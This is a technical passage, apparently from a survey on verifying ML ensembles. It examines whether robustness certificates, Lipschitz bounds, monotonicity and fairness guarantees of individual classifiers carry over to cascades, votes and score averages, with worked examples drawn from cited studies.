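A cascade can issue only true certificates without changing its labels if it issues fewer certificates. One sufficient condition for a certificate at x is that all members return the same label at x and the last member has a certificate there. To see why, consider any x′ within ε of x. If the cascade returns the label of a member with a certificate at x′, that certificate also covers x, so the member's label at x′ is the one all members return at x. If no member has a certificate at x′, the cascade returns the last member's label, which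 is the same as at x because of that member's certificate there. However, every member has to run whenever the operator wants a certificate, and the condition fails if even one member returns a different label.

*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) uses the same fact about nearby certificates to prove a different kind of guarantee. Each member of its cascade answers at an input only if the member's label is constant within a radius γ, and otherwise passes the input on. Each new member trains on the inputs where no earlier member is robust, and must be robust at radius 2γ on some share β of them. A member that is robust at radius 2γ around x will answer at every x′ within γ of x, because everything within γ of x′ is within 2γ of x. An earlier member may answer at x′ first, but it then gives x′ the same label it gives x, and the construction requires members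 to be right on nearly all unaltered inputs.

The number of members needed depends on β. If each member is robust on only 10 per cent of its inputs and an attacker may succeed on at most 10 per cent overall, the theorem requires about 30 members, each wrong on no more than 0.5 per cent of its inputs.

Mangal and colleagues list this construction among the unsound cascades, but the two results are compatible. Blum and colleagues bound the share of inputs on which an attacker can succeed, assuming that the correct label never changes within γ. An individual certificate can still be false when an earlier member is wrong at x. An operator who wants a low rate of successful attacks could therefore use their theorem, but it would not justify a decision on a particular request.

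A more direct approach is to certify the choice of member as well as the answer. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines an accurate but uncertified network with a smaller certified one, and a selection mechanism decides which of them answers. The combination has a certificate only where both the selection and the certified network's label are provably constant. In the payment example, this would require a proof that B still answers for every amount within €10 of €95, and no such proof exists.

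*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extends the design to larger models through randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. The resulting certificate holds with a stated confidence. The combined radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the answering network's. Each of the two tests may use only half of the permitted chance of error, so that their total stays within the limit.

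The accurate network classified 83.4 per cent of ImageNet test photographs correctly but had no certificates. The certified network was correct on 57.2 per cent, and correct with a certificate at a Euclidean radius of 1.0 on 42.2 per cent. One setting of the combination was correct on 80.0 per cent, and correct with a certificate at the same radius on 28.2 per cent. This improves on using either network alone, though most images still have no guarantee at that radius.

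The input can also determine which parts of a single model run. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Efficiency and Safety*, study networks with early exits, which can return an intermediate answer without running their remaining layers. They define a robustness property that accounts for these conditional paths and check it with existing solvers.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, examine mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. They tested two existing smoothing methods on three such models, using 100 sentences labelled as positive or negative. Attacks found counterexamples for 33 to 39 per cent of the certified sentences. Their own method first certifies that the router's choices stay within a limited pool of subnetworks, and then certifies the label for the model restricted to that pool. This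 reduced the rate of counterexamples to between 0 and 12 per cent, but the share of sentences certified also fell, from 86 to 96 per cent down to 22 to 64 per cent. When they required the router to choose exactly the same subnetworks every time, which they tried on one model, no sentence was certified.

Wang and colleagues attribute the false certificates to routing, but routing may not be the cause, because the standard guarantee for randomized smoothing holds for any classifier, regardless of its internal structure. The text versions of smoothing estimate one constant in their formula from samples instead of proving a bound on it, which may explain some of the failures. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about routing than the cascade results, where a proof establishes the cause.

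Routing can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested a cascade with no certificates. A small image classifier passes an input to a larger one if the small one's top score is below 0.7. Under the mildest noise on CIFAR-10, the large model was right on 84 per cent of images and the small one on 67 per cent. But noise made the small model's scores a poor guide to which images it should pass on, and better routing could have raised the cascade's accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

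### A routing rule that equals a vote

Some routing is harmless. *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2024) combines classifiers that judge whether a driving action is safe. One of its rules runs two members first and runs a third, which needs more compute, only when those two disagree.

For yes/no labels, a cascade that uses a third member only when the first two disagree always gives the same result as an equal vote among all three. If the first two agree, they already have a majority, and otherwise the third member's vote decides. Since the combined label is the same at every input, the voting condition also applies to the cascade, which has a certificate wherever at least two members return the winning label with certificates.

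Certifying the ensemble's label may take more computation than producing it. Suppose A and B both return "high risk", but only A has a certificate. The ensemble can return "high risk" without running C. At a nearby input, however, B might switch to "low risk", and C's answer would then decide the outcome. To certify the label, the operator therefore has to run C as well, and the ensemble can issue a certificate only if C also returns "high risk" with a certificate.

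The two rules are not equivalent when there are three or more labels. If A returns "low", B "medium" and C "high", the routing rule returns "high", while an equal vote is a three-way tie. Routing gives C more influence than one vote in three, but the voting condition is still safe to use. With three equal members, it requires at least two to return the winning label with certificates, so those two return the same label at every input within ε. The routing rule also returns that label at each of these inputs, because A and B either agree on it or disagree, in which case C must be one of the two members with certificates, and C's label is returned.

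## Does averaging scores keep the members' robustness?

When scores are averaged, the combined label can change even if every member's label is provably constant. Suppose A, B and C have equal weights and the threshold is again 0.5. Within the certified radius of some request, A and B each score between 0.55 and 0.95, and C always scores 0.10. A and B therefore always return "high risk" and C always returns "low risk", so all three certificates hold. At one input within the radius, A and B both score 0.95, so the average is 0.67 and the ensemble returns "high risk". At another, both score 0.55, so the average is 0.40 and the ensemble returns "low risk".

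Hard voting avoids this problem. With the same three certificates, "high risk" wins two votes to one at every input within the radius, so the ensemble's decision can be certified.

### Why label certificates are not enough

A's certificate guarantees only that its score stays at 0.5 or above. That is enough for a vote, because scores of 0.55 and 0.95 count as the same vote. An average also depends on how far each score is from the threshold, which a label certificate doesn't specify. Given only the three certificates, the average could be as low as 0.33 (A and B at 0.5, C at 0) or as high as almost 0.83 (A and B at 1, C just below 0.5). Knowing the members' scores for the original request doesn't help, since A might score 0.95 there and 0.55 nearby.

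Label certificates are enough if all members have certificates for the same class. Let c be that class, j any rival, and x′ any input in the region. Write s_i,c(x′) for member i's score for class c. Since every member's top class at x′ is c, s_i,c(x′) > s_i,j(x′) for every i. Multiplying these inequalities by non-negative weights w_i and adding them up gives

Σ w_i s_i,c(x′) > Σ w_i s_i,j(x′)

as long as at least one weight is positive. Class c therefore has the highest average score at x′, which could have been any input in the region. Each x′ has its own inequality, so the proof works even if the weights change from one input to the next.

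With two labels, the members' certificates guarantee the averaged decision only if every member with positive weight is certified for the same label. If one such member has no certificate for "high risk", it might score 0 at a nearby input where all the others score exactly 0.5, which would bring the average below 0.5. If the members voted instead, certificates from a majority would be enough.

When members have different thresholds, they can all return "high risk" while their average score falls below the ensemble's threshold. For example, if A's threshold is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, both can return "high risk" with an average of 0.4. If the ensemble's threshold is the weighted mean of the members' thresholds, their guarantees again carry over when they all agree.

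### Averaging bounds on the scores

Each member can report, instead of a label, an interval that is guaranteed to contain its score throughout the region. Many verifiers already compute such intervals. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) compares several methods, and the fastest gives the widest intervals.

If member i's score always lies between l_i and u_i, and no weight is negative, the weighted average lies between Σ w_i l_i and Σ w_i u_i. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) gives the same rule for a network layer with non-negative weights. In the opening example, the combined interval runs from 0.40 to 0.67. This interval spans the threshold, so the ensemble correctly withholds its certificate. If A and B had stayed between 0.75 and 0.95, the interval would have run from 0.53 to 0.67, and the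 ensemble could have certified "high risk" despite C's disagreement.

With three or more classes, it is better to use lower bounds on the members' margins than separate score intervals for each class. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a label is robust if its margin over every rival stays positive throughout the region. The weighted mean of the members' lower bounds is a valid lower bound for the ensemble's margin, and a member that scores the rival higher contributes a negative number. Separate intervals would lose information about how the scores move together. Suppose a member scores "fraud" between 0.4 and 0.6 and "clerical error" between 0.3 and 0.5, but "fraud" is always exactly 0.1 ahead. The intervals overlap, so they don't show that "fraud" always scores higher.

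Averaging the members' intervals can give too wide an interval for the ensemble, even when the members' intervals are narrow, because it allows for all members reaching their lowest scores at the same input. Let δ be a change to the input of between −0.1 and 0.1, and let A score 0.75 + 2δ. If B has the same formula and C stays at 0.10, the average ranges from 0.40 to 0.67, as in the opening example. If B instead scores 0.75 − 2δ, it gains what A loses, and the average stays at 0.53. B's interval is 0.55 to 0.95 in both cases, so the members' intervals alone don't show whether the ensemble is robust.

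Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, preserve this information by computing a formula for each member and rival class. The formula is a lower bound on the member's margin over that class, and it is linear in the change to the input, like 0.75 + 2δ. They average the members' formulas before looking for the worst change, so opposite slopes cancel. The resulting bound is never worse than the average of the members' separate minimums.

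The gains in their experiments were small. They trained five networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each on a random 80 per cent of the pixels. At a radius of 2/255 per pixel, the members' certified robust accuracy was between 44.9 and 45.3 per cent, and their equal-weight average reached 46.4 per cent. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3 per pixel, the average reached 56.1 per cent, slightly below the best member's 57.0. Weights tuned to increase the certified margins raised this to 57.2.

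Zhang and colleagues also had to put the members' scores on a common scale. Multiplying all of one network's raw scores by ten doesn't change its labels or robustness, but it would make that network dominate the average.

### From Lipschitz constants to a certified radius

An interval applies to one region around one request, while a Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius for every request. If a score has Lipschitz constant L, inputs at distance d from each other have scores that differ by at most L × d. When member i has constant L_i and the weights add up to 1, the average score s̄ satisfies

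|s̄(x) − s̄(x′)| ≤ Σ w_i |s_i(x) − s_i(x′)| ≤ (Σ w_i L_i) × d

The ensemble's constant is therefore at most the weighted mean of the members' constants. *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (Li, Xin and Zhang, 2021) uses the special case in which every member has a constant of 1, so the average does too.

With two labels and a single score, the label cannot change until the score reaches the threshold. The certified radius is the distance from the score to the threshold, divided by L. If each class has its own score, the top score might fall by L per unit of input change while the runner-up rises by L, so the margin can shrink by up to 2L. This gives

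radius = margin / 2L

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat larger radius for Euclidean distance. If L bounds the change in all the scores together, √2 replaces 2.

In the version of the opening example where A and B both score 0.75 + 2δ, A and B have constants of 2 and C has a constant of 0, so the average has a constant of at most 1.33. At the request, the average is 0.533, which is 0.033 above the threshold, and the certified radius is 0.025. A alone would have a radius of 0.125, because including C reduces the constant by a third but the distance to the threshold by almost nine-tenths.

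Some members have no Lipschitz constant. A decision tree's score jumps from one value to another, so its rate of change has no finite bound, and the operator would have to use intervals. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a Lipschitz constant, except those with attention layers, which most language models contain.

Where a constant exists, a useful value can be hard to find. The method that needs the least computation multiplies the constants of the network's layers, which usually gives far too high a value and so a tiny radius. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes constants that are valid only near a given input. On an MNIST network, the average certified radius was 6.14 times as large with these constants as with a simple global one. An operator who averages local constants can certify only changes within the region where all of them hold.

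### Can an average be more robust than its best member?

Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, studied when an average has a larger or smaller certificate than its members. They began by refining the Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply a score can change, regardless of direction. If an additional violation on an account never lowers A's score, then adding violations cannot turn "high risk" into "low risk", but the Lipschitz limit is the same for adding violations as for removing them.

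S-Lipschitzness, an alternative to the ordinary Lipschitz constant, describes a score by a set S that contains all of its gradients. The steepest slope that S allows in a given direction limits how fast the score can change in that direction. The certificate covers every input change that, by this limit, cannot close the margin. It always includes the region that the ordinary constant certifies, and it can extend much further in some directions. For an average of the members' scores, S contains every weighted mean of one gradient from each member.

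Petrov and colleagues then distinguish three regimes at a given input:

- The ensemble certifies every change that at least one member certifies, and some others too.
- It certifies every change that all members certify, but none that every member fails to certify.
- It certifies only some of the changes that all members certify.

The middle regime is the usual one. Their Theorem 4 shows that the ensemble is always in this regime, whatever the weights, at inputs where the members agree on both the top class and the runner-up and each member has a single set of slopes for all its classes. In one of their examples, two members have margins of 1 and 0.75 and constants of 0.5 and 0.2, which gives them radii of 1 and 1.875. Their equal-weight average has a margin of 0.875, a constant of 0.35 and a radius of 1.25. The second member alone has a larger radius at that input, but a different member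 might have the largest radius at another input.

An ensemble can have a larger margin than every member if the members agree on the top class but have different runners-up, or if they have different top classes but share a runner-up that scores nearly as high. As an example of the second case, the equal-weight average of (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0, 0.49, 0.51) is (0.255, 0.49, 0.255). The margin rises from 0.02 to 0.235, although the ensemble returns a class that neither member would choose. Proposition 3 limits how much averaging can help in either case, assuming that each member's scores are non-negative and add up to 1. Let r be the largest margin of any member, and K the number of classes.

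1. A member's top two scores add up to at most 1 and differ by at most r, so no score exceeds (1 + r)/2. The same limit applies to the average.
2. If the members agree on the top class, at least (1 − r)/2 of the average score goes to the other K − 1 classes. One of these must receive at least an equal share, (1 − r)/2(K − 1). Disagreement about the top class only leaves more for the rivals.
3. The ensemble's margin is therefore at most (1 + r)/2 − (1 − r)/2(K − 1).

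If the best member's margin is 0.5 and there are three classes, the average can have a margin of at most 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. Two members with scores of (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.75, 0, 0.25) reach this limit, because their average is (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). If all members have the same Lipschitz constant, this increases the certified radius by a quarter. With a best margin of 0.9, the limit is only 0.925, so members that are already robust gain little from averaging. With two classes, the limit equals the best member's margin, so averaging can't increase the margin of a screen that only distinguishes high from low risk beyond that of its best member.

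The possible loss is much larger. Suppose one member's scores are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another's are (0.1, 0.9, 0). Each has a margin of 0.8, but their equal-weight average is (0.5, 0.5, 0), a tie with no certified radius. By Proposition 4, weights that produce a tie exist whenever at least two members have different top classes. Other weights can avoid the tie, but weights of 0.6 and 0.4 leave a margin of only 0.16. An equal vote between these two members wouldn't be certified either.

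Proposition 6 rules out the worst regime when all members have the same top class at the input. As in the unanimous case, this is because if every member certifies a change, they all keep that class after it, and so does the average. Petrov and colleagues point out that averaging cannot improve accuracy at such inputs, because it returns the label every member already gives.

### Results on real ensembles

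Petrov and colleagues tested four ensembles of image classifiers that another research group had trained and released. Three of the ensembles had six CIFAR-10 networks each, and the fourth had three ImageNet networks. Petrov and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to each network separately, then averaged the smoothed scores with equal weights. They used the same amount of noise for every member of an ensemble, so the members had the same known Lipschitz constant and their certified radii could be compared by comparing their margins. They tested each CIFAR-10 ensemble on 1,000 images and the ImageNet ensemble on 500.

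| Ensemble and noise level | Margin above best member's, % of images | Margin below worst member's, % of images | Margin above one chosen member's, % of images | Mean margin, ensemble | Mean margin, chosen member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0 | 3.9 | 35.5 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0 | 4.1 | 43.7 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0 | 3.3 | 47.6 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.4 | 10.2 | 43.2 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

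On more than half of the images, each ensemble had a smaller certificate than the single member chosen for comparison. Results for the other members were similar. Petrov and colleagues conclude that an operator who cares about robustness would do better to use one of the members than the ensemble.

That advice seems too strong. The mean margins differ by at most 0.03, and the comparison counts a large margin as robustness even when the label is wrong. Averaging reduces the margin most where members disagree, which is also where a single member is more likely to be wrong. On one CIFAR-10 image, the six networks were split between "horse" and "deer". The smallest member margin was 0.09, while the ensemble's was 0.007. Petrov and colleagues say that people would probably find the image confusing too, and that low robustness there may be a sign of better calibration, meaning that the scores reflect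 the chance of being right.

Averaging sometimes improves certified robust accuracy, which counts only correct labels. When Li and colleagues averaged ten small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, certified robust accuracy rose from 67.4 per cent for a single network to 73.4 per cent. With five much larger networks it fell slightly, from 79.0 to 78.5 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and from 93.1 to 92.8 per cent on MNIST. This fits the theory, in which robust members have the least to gain. They also report a gain for small networks on CIFAR-10, from 29.5 to 33.4 per cent, but that result is doubtful because only 31.4 per cent of the images were still classified correctly under an actual attack, and certified robust accuracy at the same radius cannot be higher than that.

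### What other certificates might add

Theorem 4 concerns certificates based on slopes, and an ensemble may be more robust than such certificates can show. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that abstract interpretation, or solvers that use the network's exact formulas, might certify more robustness.

For example, suppose the ensemble contains only A and B, with A scoring 0.75 + 2δ and B scoring 0.75 − 2δ, both capped at 0 and 1. Each member's label holds for changes of up to 0.125 in either direction. Both members have a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound for their average is also 2, which certifies a radius of 0.125, the same as for each member. Because the slopes have opposite signs, the average never changes by more than 1 per unit, and taking this into account doubles the certified radius to 0.25. The average actually stays above 0.5 for all changes smaller than 0.375,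 three times the radius certified from the constants alone.

No verifier can certify a tie. With two labels, if every member has switched from "high risk" to "low risk" at an input, the average must switch too, because it follows the members whenever they all agree on a label.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of these ideas in *CEAR*. They averaged five networks and then smoothed the ensemble as a whole, whereas Petrov and colleagues did these steps in the reverse order. At the highest noise level and a Euclidean radius of 1.0, their weighted average was correct and certified on 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 11 per cent for a single smoothed network. They also trained the members differently from the single network, so averaging may account for only part of the gain.

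Cancellation requires members that respond differently to the same change, and training them for low Lipschitz constants may make their responses more similar. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) trained groups of three image classifiers under increasingly strict limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant. The individual networks became more robust, but an attack that fooled one of them also became more likely to fool the others. Adding a training penalty for networks whose layers were sensitive to the same directions raised the ensembles' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points under attacks designed without access to the ensemble's internals. These results come from attacks rather than proofs, so they do not directly show how certificates would change.

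## Do monotonicity and fairness carry over?

Monotonicity carries over to a vote or an average if the weights are fixed and nonnegative. Whether fairness carries over depends on its definition and on how the members' decisions are related. Both properties concern pairs of inputs, such as an account with two earlier violations and the same account with three, and one certificate covers all such pairs.

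### Why monotone members make a monotone ensemble

Let x′ differ from x only by one more violation, and suppose every member's score is monotone in violations, so that s_i(x′) ≥ s_i(x). Multiplying each inequality by a weight w_i ≥ 0 and adding them up gives

Σ w_i s_i(x′) ≥ Σ w_i s_i(x)

so the average is monotone too. If the ensemble compares this average with a fixed threshold, the extra violation can change the label from "low risk" to "high risk" but never the other way.

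For hard voting, suppose member i votes "high risk" when its score reaches a threshold t_i. If it votes "high risk" at x, then s_i(x′) ≥ s_i(x) ≥ t_i, so it also votes "high risk" at x′. The weighted total of "high risk" votes therefore cannot fall, even if the thresholds differ between members.

The same reasoning works for any aggregation rule whose output never falls when a member's output rises, including the median and "flag if any member flags". A rule made of handwritten conditions needs its own proof. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) give such a proof in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, for a tool that combines several scores but isn't a classifier ensemble. The tool uses ratings of a project's security controls, from 0 to 3, to rate how feasible each type of attack is. They verified over all possible ratings that strengthening a control never makes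 an attack look more feasible.

One negative weight is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the ensemble's score is 1.5 times A's score minus 0.5 times B's. If an extra violation raises A's score by 0.05 and B's by 0.20, the ensemble's score falls by 0.025 (0.075 − 0.10 = −0.025). A negative weight is appropriate only for a member whose score falls as violations rise, such as one that rates how trustworthy an account is.

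As with robustness, proofs about members' labels are enough if the ensemble votes, but not if it averages scores. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines monotonicity for the label, whereas Wurm defines it for the score. Suppose an extra violation lowers A's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves B's at 0.3. Neither member's label changes, but their equal-weight average falls from 0.6 to 0.45, which changes the ensemble's label from "high risk" to "low risk".

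The same is true of Bollig's fairness condition for loan decisions. If each member gives the same label to two applicants who differ only in gender, so does a vote, but an average may not.

A cascade can break monotonicity because an extra violation may change which member answers. Suppose A returns "low risk" without a certificate and B returns "high risk" with one, so the cascade returns "high risk". With one more violation, A's verifier might certify "low risk", and the cascade would return that instead.

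With two labels, this can happen only if a verifier is incomplete. Suppose A returns "low risk" for every input within ε of the request with the extra violation. Since A is monotone, it also returns "low risk" for every input within ε of the original request, provided the two regions have the same shape. A complete verifier would have certified A there too, and B would not have supplied the answer.

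### Checking one tree at a time

Proving monotonicity member by member can save much computation. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) studied models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, using data from 7,291 sites affected by the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One requirement was that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk.

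Kumar used XGBoost, which trains decision trees one after another and adds up their outputs, so each tree is a member with a weight of 1. An unconstrained model with 100 trees classified 82.5 per cent of test sites correctly, but the solver found a site where increasing the peak ground acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the score.

Kumar then retrained the model with XGBoost's built-in monotonicity constraints and proved in two ways that the new model was monotone in shaking. The direct method, which compares two copies of the whole model, took 480 seconds. In the other method, the solver checked each tree separately, which is sufficient because a sum is monotone if each of its components is (Kumar's Proposition 1). All 100 checks together took 0.6 seconds.

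The constraints reduced accuracy to 69.3 per cent. None of the 33 model variants Kumar trained was both more than 80 per cent accurate and monotone in shaking in all tests. The constrained model still violated another of Kumar's rules by predicting sliding at some inputs with groundwater more than 5 metres deep.

The tree-by-tree test is sufficient but not necessary for monotonicity. If an extra violation always lowers A's score by 0.02 and raises B's by 0.05, their equal-weight average rises by 0.015, even though A is not monotone. Boosted trees may well behave like this, because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. When a member fails the test, bounds on how much each score can change may still show whether the ensemble is monotone. If they don't, the operator has to use the direct method.

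Kumar also assesses the explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up functions of one or two features each. Kumar classifies an unconstrained version as violating monotonicity because its function of shaking alone has 272 non-monotone segments. This does not establish a violation, since the functions of two features could in principle compensate for those segments. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence. When Kumar varied the shaking at 120 sampled site profiles, unconstrained models of this type violated monotonicity at 116 of them.

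The absence of glitches, a weaker requirement than monotonicity, may not carry over. Chandra and colleagues define a glitch as a sharp rise and fall in the output, or a fall and rise, as one feature increases over a small range. In a breast cancer model, they found that the predicted likelihood of malignancy fell and then rose as a measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

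Monotone models have no glitches, but averaging models without glitches can create one. Suppose model A's score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at a payment of €100, and model B's drops from 0.8 to 0.2 at €101. Each score changes in only one direction, but their average rises from 0.5 to 0.8 at €100 and falls back to 0.5 at €101.

### Similar treatment for similar people

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, ask whether systems built from fair classifiers are fair. They focus on individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of each outcome. It needs a measure D of how different two people are for the task in question, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a classifier flags person u with probability p_u and person v with probability p_v, it is individually fair when, for all u and v,

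|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

This is a Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1, where D is the distance between inputs. A weighted average of the members' probabilities therefore preserves it if all members use the same D. If they use different measures, the average satisfies the condition only for the weighted mean of those measures. For example, if A's measure puts two applicants 0.05 apart and B's puts them 0.35 apart, their equal-weight average may give the applicants probabilities that differ by up to 0.20, four times the limit under A's measure.

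Applying a threshold can break the guarantee. With a threshold of 0.5, average scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions, however similar the two people are. An operator could instead flag each person at random with a probability equal to the average score. This preserves individual fairness, but two identical requests can then get different answers. The operator could also guarantee the same label only within a certified radius. A person with an average score of 0.60 would then get the same label as everyone less than 0.10 away.

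Some rules break individual fairness even without a threshold. Suppose two members each flag u with probability 0.3 and v with probability 0.4, and D allows a difference of 0.10. The members decide independently, and the ensemble flags a person if either member does. It flags u with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and v with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The difference is 0.13, which is more than D allows.

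With two identical members, this rule multiplies the difference between p_u and p_v by 2 − p_u − p_v, so the difference grows whenever p_u + p_v < 1. Dwork and Ilvento use this fact to prove that the rule can break fairness for any measure D under which some pair of people is neither identical nor maximally different.

Adding more members eventually shrinks the difference between the two probabilities, because both approach 1. In the example, the difference stays above 0.10 with three or four members and falls to 0.09 with five. When flags are rare, combining members can widen the difference much more. If ten members each flag u with probability 0.01 and v with probability 0.02, the ensemble flags them with probabilities of about 0.096 and 0.183, so the difference is almost nine times as large as for one member.

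Dwork and Ilvento also show that a fair ensemble stays fair under this rule when the operator adds a fair member, provided the ensemble and the new member each flag every person with probability at least one half. This condition might suit their example of college admissions, where a student needs only one acceptance, but few risk screens flag half of all requests.

Majority voting has the same weakness for probabilities near one half. If three independent members each flag u with probability 0.45 and v with probability 0.55, the majority flags them with probabilities of about 0.43 and 0.57. The difference grows from 0.10 to 0.15, and with nine members it reaches 0.24. As the number of members grows, the vote approaches a threshold at 0.5.

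These failures depend on the members' random decisions being independent. Suppose all members instead share one random number between 0 and 1, and each flags a person if the number is below its own probability for that person. Each member still flags each person with the same probability as before. The "any member" rule now flags with the highest member's probability, and an equal-weight majority vote among an odd number of members flags with the median probability. If no member's probability differs by more than D(u, v) between people u and v, neither the highest nor the median does, so both rules are individually fair.

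A further problem is that members that assess different things may have no common measure of similarity. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten equally qualified students who are all admitted to a university. Two can pay without help, while the others need financial aid, which the university offers to every student with the same probability. Admissions and financial aid each seem fair, but only the two students who can pay are certain to be able to attend.

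### Fair constructions and unfair-looking parts

Dwork and Ilvento design several fair systems, none of which is a vote. One concerns advertisers competing for a single space on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods bids for the first person with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, and always wins when both advertisers bid. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.4.

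Their solution is to pick one advertiser at random, using the same odds for every person, and run only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, each person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.25. But the space stays empty more often. The first person's chance of seeing any advertisement, for example, falls from 90 to 65 per cent. An ensemble that picks one member at random in this way flags each person with a probability equal to the weighted average of the members' probabilities.

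Two other constructions select a fixed number of people, which could help an operator whose staff can review only 50 requests a day. The first puts everyone in random order and applies a fair classifier to each person in turn until it has filled all the places. If the number of people left equals the number of places left, it takes everyone left. The second considers every possible group of the right size and picks one with a probability proportional to the sum of its members' selection probabilities under the classifier. This is fair if the classifier selects enough people on average, but the number of groups can make it impractical.

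An ensemble can also be fair when its members are not. If member A scores one of two similar people 0.2 higher than the other, and member B scores that same person 0.2 lower, the equal-weight average of A and B gives both people the same score.

In an example based on one of Dwork and Ilvento's, a school's football team chooses its players before the orchestra does, and nobody can join both. Two students are equally musical, but the first has a 50 per cent chance of joining the football team and the second has none. If the orchestra accepts each available student of their ability with probability 0.6, their overall chances of joining it are 0.3 and 0.6. The orchestra can equalize these chances at 0.3 by considering the second student only half of the time. An auditor who examined only the orchestra's selection would then wrongly conclude that the system was unfair.

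### Equal rates across groups

Group fairness compares rates between groups instead of comparing individuals. Suppose two groups have ten people each, and each of three ensemble members flags three people in each group. In the first group, all three members flag the same people, while in the second, no two members flag the same person.

| Rule | Flagged in first group, % | Flagged in second group, % |
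|---|---|---|
| Any single member | 30 | 30 |
| Majority vote | 30 | 0 |
| Flag if any member flags | 30 | 90 |
| One member picked at random, on average | 30 | 30 |

Every member can flag both groups at the same rate while the majority vote flags 30 per cent of one group and nobody in the other. The members' certificates cannot rule this out because they don't cover how the members' flags overlap. If each member's mean scores are equal across groups, averaging the members' scores keeps the means equal, but this does not guarantee that the same share of each group scores above a threshold.

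Differences in group rates can also be misleading. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 0.75 chance of acceptance, while in the other group half the people have a chance of 1 and the rest have a chance of 0.5. Both groups average 0.75. If everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, the averages become 0.94 and 0.875, which violates group fairness even though individuals' chances are now closer together.

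*OxEnsemble* (2025) gives a condition under which some group guarantees carry over. The paper calls an ensemble competent if the ensemble is more likely to be confidently right than confidently wrong, and it requires a version of this within each group. If every member then achieves a minimum rate for each group, such as catching 80 per cent of high-risk cases, the ensemble does too. If each member's error rates are approximately equal across groups, the ensemble's are also approximately equal. The condition excludes cases like the table's second group, where most members would be wrong about every person if all ten were high risk. But competence depends on how the members' errors overlap, so an operator cannot derive it from the members' individual certificates.

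Choosing the decision-maker case by case, as a cascade does, can also break group fairness. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example in which a classifier and a human expert are each fair across the whole population, but a system that divides cases between them is not, because each may be unfair on the cases it receives.

In practice, combining models often makes error rates more equal between groups. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models' error rates differed widely between groups, but that ensembles usually removed most of the difference. On COMPAS, a widely used dataset about reoffending, the ensembles' false positive rates differed between groups by only 1.8 to 3 percentage points. These are measurements on particular datasets, so they don't guarantee the same result for another ensemble.

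An operator can verify a particular ensemble as a whole to prove that it is fair. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents a method that also measures how often an ensemble is unfair. The trees divide the possible inputs into boxes, and all inputs in a box get the same score. A solver looks for pairs of boxes that have different labels even though a person in one differs from a person in the other only in a sensitive feature such as age. The operator can also allow slight differences in other features. The sizes of these boxes show what share of inputs is affected.

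Zhao and colleagues tested models with 50 small trees on five datasets. The method gave an exact answer in all 25 settings, in 131 seconds on average. In a model that predicts whether a bank's customers will open a term deposit, changing only the customer's age could not alter the prediction for 91.8 per cent of possible inputs. In a model that predicts income, changing only race or only gender never altered the prediction. The percentages count all possible inputs equally, including combinations that no real customer has, so the share of actual customers affected could be higher or lower.

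## What do learned or changing weights leave unproved?

Most guarantees for averaged scores assume the weights are fixed in advance. In practice, a training procedure may choose them, an operator may retune them every month, or a separate network may set new ones for each request. The members' proofs imply less about the combined decision when the weights can change more freely.

### Fixed weights, and weights within a range

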